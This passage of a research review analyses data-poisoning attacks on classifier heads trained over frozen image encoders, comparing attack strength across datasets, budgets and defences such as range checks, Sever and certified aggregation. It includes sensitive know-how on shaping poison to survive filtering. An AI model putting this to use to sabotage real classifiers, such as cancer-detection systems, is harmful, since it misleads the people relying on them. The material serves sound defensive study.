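Ye and colleagues compared the two on a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, with a limit of 8/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.11% to 26.52% with EMN and 29.85% with TAP. To see how much the networks were still learning, they measured how far the training loss could change when each layer's weights moved slightly, and counted the weights above a threshold as learnable. EMN left 0.187 times as many learnable weights as clean data, while TAP left 1.639 times as many. They did not test pre-trained or frozen extractors. (The measure is a poor guide to damage.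 On a 100-class part of ImageNet, robust error-minimising noise left 1.280 times as many learnable weights, yet accuracy was only 4.90%.)

False lessons could harm a frozen extractor's head much more than shortcuts do, because they can use existing features. In the two-feature example, if the noise shifts the genuine feature by 2 units in the wrong direction, the feature's average in the training data becomes $-0.72y$, so the head gives it a negative weight. The head's accuracy on clean images is then only 10%, compared with 53% for a shortcut ten times as large ($r=20$).

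With ten classes, the attacker could give frog images the features of trucks while keeping the label "frog", so that the head learns to classify trucks as frogs. As with adversarial examples, the noise only has to move most images across a decision boundary, and there are no clean images to correct the head. The effect would probably be smaller than in the example, since a real head has 512 features and could use those the noise leaves unchanged.

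Testing this would take little computation. An experimenter could run training sets made with TAP, BAIT and SSC through a frozen extractor once, train a head on the resulting features and measure its accuracy on clean images. The strongest test of TAP would use noise made with the frozen extractor itself. Until someone reports such results, there is good evidence that a fixed encoder protects against EMN, but not that it protects against unlearnable examples in general.

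## When each approach works: datasets, encoders, budgets and filtering

Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the same indiscriminate attacks in the more realistic transfer setting, where a CIFAR-10 head on an ImageNet ResNet-50 reaches 93.03% accuracy without poison. The table gives the drops in percentage points.

| Attack | 3% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC on images, no constraints | 39.35 | 40.19 | 42.99 | 43.55 |
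| TGDA, with constraints | 3.32 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 13.06 |
| GC on images, with constraints | 4.40 | 5.59 | 13.51 | 16.98 |
| Decoder inversion | 5.11 | 6.07 | 13.76 | 18.97 |
| Feature matching, $\beta=0.25$ | 21.53 | 27.99 | 35.10 | 42.34 |
| Feature matching, $\beta=0.1$ | 33.45 | 35.29 | 42.29 | 43.40 |
| GC on features | 43.02 | 43.02 | 43.02 | 43.02 |

Without constraints, GC on images does 90% of its target head's damage with 1,500 images, but their magnitude is about 290 times that of clean ones. The constraints cut the drop it causes to 4.40 points. Feature matching at $\beta=0.25$ does half the damage of inserting the poisoned features directly, but only 17% in the same-dataset setting.

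### The images behind the 21-point drop

Most of that damage comes from images with pixel values too large for an ordinary image file to store. In the same-dataset setting, $\beta=0.25$ kept pixel values in roughly the normal range, but here 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images (12.1%) had abnormally large values and visibly more noise. When Lu and colleagues removed those images before training the head, the drop shrank from 21.53 points to 7.21. At $\beta=0.1$ they removed 274 images, and the drop shrank from 33.45 points to 6.65.

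Removing about an eighth of the poison eliminated two-thirds of the damage, probably because a few images with very large features outweighed many ordinary ones.

Loosening the closeness penalty doesn't help the attacker if the victim checks the pixel range. The looser attack does 12 points more damage than the tighter one before the check but half a point less after it, perhaps because fewer of its images pass the check.

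But an in-range attack could have a larger effect than the 7.21 points. An attacker who expected a range check could clip the pixels at every step of the search and keep all 1,500 images, but Lu and colleagues report no such run here either.

Values of $\beta$ are also hard to compare between the two settings. Enlarging each CIFAR-10 image for the ResNet-50 gives it 49 times as many pixel values, and the ResNet-50 outputs four times as many features as the ResNet-18. Both terms of the matching objective are sums, so the same $\beta$ can balance them differently. Lu and colleagues don't say whether the attacker alters the small image or the enlarged one. If the attacker alters the enlarged one, the poison may contain fine detail that a 32 by 32 file can't store, and the attack would then need a victim who accepts larger files.

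### Other encoders and datasets

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison at a 3% fraction with two other extractors and two other datasets, each time removing the abnormal images from feature matching. One extractor is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The other is OpenAI's ResNet-50 version of the CLIP image encoder. The datasets are CIFAR-100 and PatchCamelyon, which contains microscope images of lymph node tissue labelled by whether they show metastatic cancer. The tests on these two datasets use the same ImageNet ResNet-50 as before.

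| Extractor and dataset | Clean accuracy | GC on images, with constraints | Feature matching, filtered | GC on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 4.40 | 7.21 | 43.02 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 4.28 | 6.33 | 46.51 |
| CLIP encoder, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 4.39 | 7.05 | 42.99 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 3.29 | 6.69 | 37.99 |
| ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 11.03 | 15.33 | 50.00 |

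Feature matching does more damage in every row, by 2.05 to 4.30 points. It still does 31 to 40 points less damage than the poisoned features would if the attacker could insert them directly. That gap probably overstates the room for improvement, because GC can choose features that no image produces.

Each of the two image attacks has an advantage in this comparison. Constrained GC keeps all its images because it clips them, while the filter removes some of feature matching's. But feature matching puts less weight on staying close to the clean images, which could explain its lead both here and in the same-dataset setting.

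Which classifier looks worst hit depends on whether the damage is measured in percentage points or relative to the original error rate. The transformer has the smallest drop in points in the table, but filtered feature matching raises its error rate from 1.10% to 7.43%, nearly seven times as high. On CIFAR-100 the error rate rises by a third, from 20.10% to 26.79%. Someone who chose the transformer for its low error rate would lose most of that advantage.

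PatchCamelyon has two classes, so random guessing would score about 50% if they are equally common. Direct feature poisoning lowers the head's accuracy to 29.12%, so the head misclassifies most images. Filtered feature matching leaves accuracy at 63.79%, about halfway between clean accuracy and chance.

Lu and colleagues also tried an Inception-v3 network early on. They write in *SaTML Rebuttal* that the findings were the same, but give no attack figures. They dismiss the network as weak because its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 78%.

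### Larger poisoning fractions

Only the vision transformer has filtered results above 3%.

| Attack on the vision transformer | 3% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC on images, with constraints | 4.28 | 5.99 | 13.12 | 17.66 |
| Feature matching, filtered | 6.33 | 7.89 | 15.04 | 19.27 |
| GC on features | 46.51 | 46.51 | 46.51 | 46.51 |

Feature matching does 48% more damage than constrained GC at a 3% poisoning budget but only 9% more at 100%. This narrowing may be specific to the transformer, because in the same-dataset setting the lead in percentage points grew with the budget.

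Additional poisoned images do less and less damage. The first 1,500 reduce the victim's correct predictions on the test set by 633, or one for every 2.4 images. The next 48,500 reduce them by another 1,294, or one for every 37. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack effective only if it raises the error rate by more than the poisoning fraction. Both attacks on the transformer meet this criterion at 3% poisoning but not at 10% or above.

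As in the same-dataset setting, a larger budget lets each image contribute less, so limiting the images weakens the attack less. In the unconstrained attack on the ResNet-50, their magnitude falls from 290 times normal with a 3% budget to 14 times with a 100% budget.

For the ResNet-50, unfiltered feature matching causes a drop of 42.34 points at 100%, almost as large as the drop from poisoned features. We don't know how many of those 50,000 images are out of range, so we can't tell whether any of this extra damage would remain after a range check.

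### Does domain shift make a head easier to poison?

Lu and colleagues conclude that the transfer setting is more vulnerable and suggest that the shift from ImageNet to the new dataset is a large part of the reason. They see further support in the result for PatchCamelyon, whose images look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Lu's thesis states this more strongly, listing the danger of drastic domain shifts among its main findings.

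Comparing the two settings doesn't isolate the effect of the shift, because they also differ in the network, the pre-training method, the image size and the number of features. The transfer setting's target head also has a larger drop, 43.50 points compared with 36.71. Any of these differences could account for a point or two, and the gaps between the settings at 3% are about that small once the images have to stay in range. Constrained GC causes a drop of 2.50 points in the same-dataset setting and 4.40 in the transfer setting, while feature matching causes drops of 6.30 and 7.21.

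PatchCamelyon is better evidence because the extractor is the same as for CIFAR-10. But the task has two classes instead of ten, and the head learns from 5,000 randomly chosen images, with 150 poisons. An experimenter could test whether these differences matter by training a head on 5,000 images from two similar CIFAR-10 classes, plus 150 poisons. If accuracy fell by about 15 points, as it did on PatchCamelyon, the PatchCamelyon result could be explained without a larger domain shift.

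Low clean accuracy doesn't explain it either. The CIFAR-100 head is almost exactly as accurate as the PatchCamelyon head, yet feature matching does less than half as much damage to it.

Suya and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation, based on how far apart the classes are and how much room the attacker has. They project the data onto the clean head's weight vector $w$ and measure the distance between the two class averages (Sep), the spread within the classes (SD), and the width of the set of admissible poison (Size). Heads should be hard to poison when Sep is large compared with SD and Size. The table shows some of their results for logistic regression with 3% poison, using the strongest of four attacks. Dogfish is the dog-and-fish dataset mentioned earlier, Enron is a collection of emails for spam detection, and Adult is a table of personal data.

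| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.6% | 2.3 | 6.28 | 0.27 |
| Adult | 20.1% | 2.5 | 4.62 | 0.27 |
| Dogfish | 1.7% | 6.8 | 5.03 | 0.09 |
| Enron | 2.5% | 33.1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

Adult is hard to poison even though the head trained on clean data misclassifies about a fifth of examples, so clean error is again a poor guide to how easily a dataset can be poisoned.

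A short argument shows why the attacker's room matters. Take the hinge loss, which is zero for points well on the right side of the boundary and at least 1 for every misclassified point. The error of the poisoned head $h_p$ on clean data can't exceed its average clean loss $L_\mu(h_p)$. Since $h_p$ minimises the loss on the pooled data, its pooled loss is no higher than that of the clean head $h_c$:

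$$\text{error}(h_p)\le L_\mu(h_p)+\epsilon_d L_\nu(h_p)\le L_\mu(h_c)+\epsilon_d L_\nu(h_c)\le L_\mu(h_c)+\epsilon_d\,(1+\text{Size}).$$

The last step holds because, if the clean boundary crosses the admissible set, a poison on the wrong side of the boundary can't be further from it than the set's width. If the clean loss is 0.05 and the poison fraction is 3%, a width of 4 limits the poisoned head's error to 20%, while a width of 40 gives an uninformative bound above 100%.

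In another experiment, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate trucks from ships using features from a small older network (LeNet) and from a ResNet-18 at different stages of its training on CIFAR-10. The attacker could choose any feature vector whose entries lay within the range found in clean data. Better extractors separated the classes more clearly, and poisoning did less damage. The increase in error had a correlation of −0.98 with each of the two ratios. The conclusions were similar when the extractors had not been trained on trucks or ships. Suya and colleagues note that these results show correlation, not causation.

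Separability and domain shift could be compatible explanations. An extractor trained on everyday photographs may separate healthy from cancerous tissue poorly, and that could be how the shift makes the head vulnerable. If so, a dataset whose classes separate well would be safe and one whose classes overlap would be vulnerable, however closely either resembles the training photographs. Lu and colleagues don't report Sep/SD for PatchCamelyon, though anyone with the features could calculate it in minutes.

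The ratios may also be less informative about attacks that have to use images. The attacker in the truck-and-ship experiment could choose any feature vector in the permitted range, while an attacker with images also depends on the extractor's weak directions. Better features also didn't always give more protection. The ResNet-50 has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the ResNet-18 but loses slightly more to in-range poison.

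### Filtering by gradient

A range check catches only crude poison. *SaTML Rebuttal* has a test with Sever, a defence that Diakonikolas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Sever looks for training samples whose gradients are unusual. If $g_i$ is the gradient of sample $i$ on the trained model and $\bar g$ the average over all samples, it finds the direction $v$ along which the gradients vary most and gives each sample the score

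$$\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

It then discards the samples with the highest scores, and the victim retrains on the rest. Lu and colleagues tested it in the same-dataset setting at a 3% fraction.

| Attack | Drop without Sever | Drop with Sever |
|---|---|---|
| GC on images, no constraints | 29.54 | 1.10 |
| GC on images, with constraints | 2.50 | 1.30 |
| Feature matching, $\beta=0.05$ | 14.37 | 3.39 |
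| Feature matching, $\beta=0.25$ | 6.30 | 5.60 |

The filter reverses the order of the attacks. Unconstrained GC goes from the most harmful to the least, presumably because its enormous images produce very large gradients. Feature matching at $\beta=0.25$ keeps 89% of its effect and becomes the strongest of the four. An attacker who expects filtering therefore does better with images that stay close to clean ones.

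Lu and colleagues give no result for Sever on unpoisoned data. Discarding 3% of a clean training set may itself lower accuracy, so the 1.10 and 1.30 points could be partly due to the defence. They also base the number of discarded samples on the poisoning fraction, which a real victim wouldn't know.

Sever may protect less well against larger poisoning budgets. In Lu's thesis, it cut the damage that unclipped GC did to logistic regression on MNIST from 22.79 points to 12.81 at a 3% budget, but only from 63.83 to 59.79 at 10%. Once the poison is a large share of the data, its gradients may no longer look like outliers. There is no comparable result for a frozen extractor above 3%.

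None of the attacks in the Sever test adapted to the filter, but poison designed with a filter in mind can still do a lot of damage. Suya and colleagues (2023) protected a classifier for the Enron emails with two filters that discard points lying too far from the clean data. The best attack raised the classifier's error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters.

Other defences give guarantees that hold for any attack within a budget. Deep partition aggregation splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote. Each poisoned image lands in one part, so it can change only one vote. On MNIST, with 1,200 parts and a 0.8% poisoning fraction, it reduced GC's damage to logistic regression from 8.25 points to 4.68, while lowering clean accuracy by about a point. Training thousands of linear heads on stored features would take little compute.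 But 1,500 poisons could change 1,500 votes, so a guaranteed prediction would need a lead of more than 3,000 votes. That would require more than 3,000 heads, each trained on only about 17 images.

With very small training sets, trimming can guarantee that poisoning won't change a prediction. *FCert* (2024) does this for classifiers that use a frozen encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2 and a few labelled examples per class. Suppose a class has ten examples. The classifier sorts their distances from the test image in feature space, drops the three smallest and the three largest, and averages the middle four. An attacker who changes three examples can shift the sorted list by at most three places, so the result stays between the averages of the four smallest and the four largest clean distances. If the right class remains closest even in the worst case, the attacker can't change the prediction.

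*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds CLIP's text descriptions of the classes. With three poisoned examples on a subset of ImageNet, its method guaranteed correct predictions for 92% of test images, compared with 70% for *FCert*. Such guarantees cover any feature vector the attacker might want, whether or not an image with those features exists. But they don't apply to the linear head that GC and feature matching attack, because these classifiers compare distances instead of training a head.

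### Poison made for a different extractor

All the results so far assume that the attacker has the victim's exact extractor. To test the attack without that assumption, Lu and colleagues added the unconstrained GC images made for the ResNet-18 to the training data for a head on a pre-trained ResNet-50. The drop shrank from 29.54 points to 6.23. Images a hundred times too large probably produce large features in any network, but in the ResNet-50 those features apparently point mostly in less harmful directions.

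*SaTML Rebuttal* gives no such figure for in-range poison. Feature matching could suffer even more, since it fits each image to features that only one extractor defines. An attacker could match features in several extractors at once, as convex polytope does for targeted attacks, but the search already has difficulty meeting its conditions, and this would add more.

A builder who keeps the choice of extractor private may therefore gain some protection, as long as the attacker can't guess it.

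### How far to trust the figures

The results for adding poison in the transfer setting come from one research group, and Lu's thesis repeats the main ones without new runs. A short search found no independent replication, no defence designed specifically against feature matching, and no test of these attacks on newer encoders such as DINOv2 or DINOv3. Much recent work on poisoning and CLIP deals with the encoder's own training data. For example, *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons the captions used in pre-training, and *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) reassigns captions to protect against such attacks.

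These results have no error bars either. Feature matching's lead on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to come from chance differences in which test images the head gets right, because with 10,000 test images those would usually amount to less than a point. How much the results vary with the choice of starting images is unknown. The five comparisons agree, but they share code and settings, and three share an extractor, so they are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

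GC's results on the ResNet-50's features also look odd, because the head has exactly 50.01% accuracy at all four poisoning fractions. Four separate retraining runs could match this closely if each reached the target head, but that head scores 49.53%. Lu and colleagues may have run the attack once and copied the result across the row. This hardly affects the comparison at 3%, but it makes the flat ceiling at larger budgets less certain than it appears.

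Lu acknowledges in the thesis that such attacks require the attacker to know a lot and may not always be realistic. An attacker without the clean training data would have to estimate the clean gradient from a similar dataset, and any error would leave part of the real gradient uncancelled. Anyone can download CIFAR-10, but a hospital's tissue images would be much harder to obtain, so the largest drop in the comparison may also be one of the hardest to reproduce in practice.
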